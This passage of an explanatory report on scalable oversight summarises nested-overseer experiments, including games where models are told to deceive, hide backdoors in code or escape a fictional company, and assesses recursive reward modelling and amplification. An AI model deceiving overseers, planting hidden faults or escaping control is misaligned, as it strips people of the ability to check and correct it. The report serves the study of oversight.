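| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |

More levels make each step easier but add chances to fail, so four levels work best here. If the task doesn't favour the overseer to begin with, extra levels make failure more likely.

Engels and colleagues then measured how well language models played four games and estimated how often the best chain would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

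| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate scores by far the highest of the four, but its result is hardly better than chance, because a judge who guesses would be right half the time. All four figures fall further as the gap grows.

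These are projections from single-level games, and they assume that success at one level doesn't affect the next. The researchers also told the models to deceive, whereas a trained model might deceive more skilfully or not at all. The overseers in these games catch opponents but don't train them. The results are a reason to doubt that adding levels will make oversight safe, but they don't measure how errors spread through a real chain of training.

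### How far the two proposals have been realised

| Test | Recursive reward modelling | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ran the protocol as specified | Mostly, in the book project, with one model in every role | Only on puzzles, with a program in place of the person |
| It trained a model | Yes, the book summariser | Yes, on the puzzles; the book project used a variant |
| It helped where the judge alone fails | Yes, in part: assisted workers found more planted flaws, and workers could judge parts of books they had not read | Not shown for a person dividing real questions |
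| Developers use it in production | Not shown | Not shown; teams of agents delegate work but don't complete the training loop |
| Its errors don't grow | No, in the book project | Accuracy fell only slightly on the puzzles; errors compounded in the books |

Some would say that developers have in substance carried out recursive reward modelling, because models now criticise, check and grade other models' work, and training uses the results. Leike and colleagues expected people to do a smaller share of the evaluation as the chain grew, and to leave more of the details to automated systems once they trusted those systems. On this view, a model that grades answers by a rubric is a late stage of the plan.

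The difficulty with this view is that the 2018 plan required people to check each assistant before relying on it to judge the next agent. RLAIF uses a model as the judge without going through those stages, and CriticGPT kept a person in charge but stopped after the first stage. Developers now use AI to evaluate AI, but they haven't yet built the chain of checked assistants that was meant to make its verdicts trustworthy. Amplification has made less progress. Agents that delegate to one another follow its outline, but the person whose judgement it was meant to extend has no regular part in their work.
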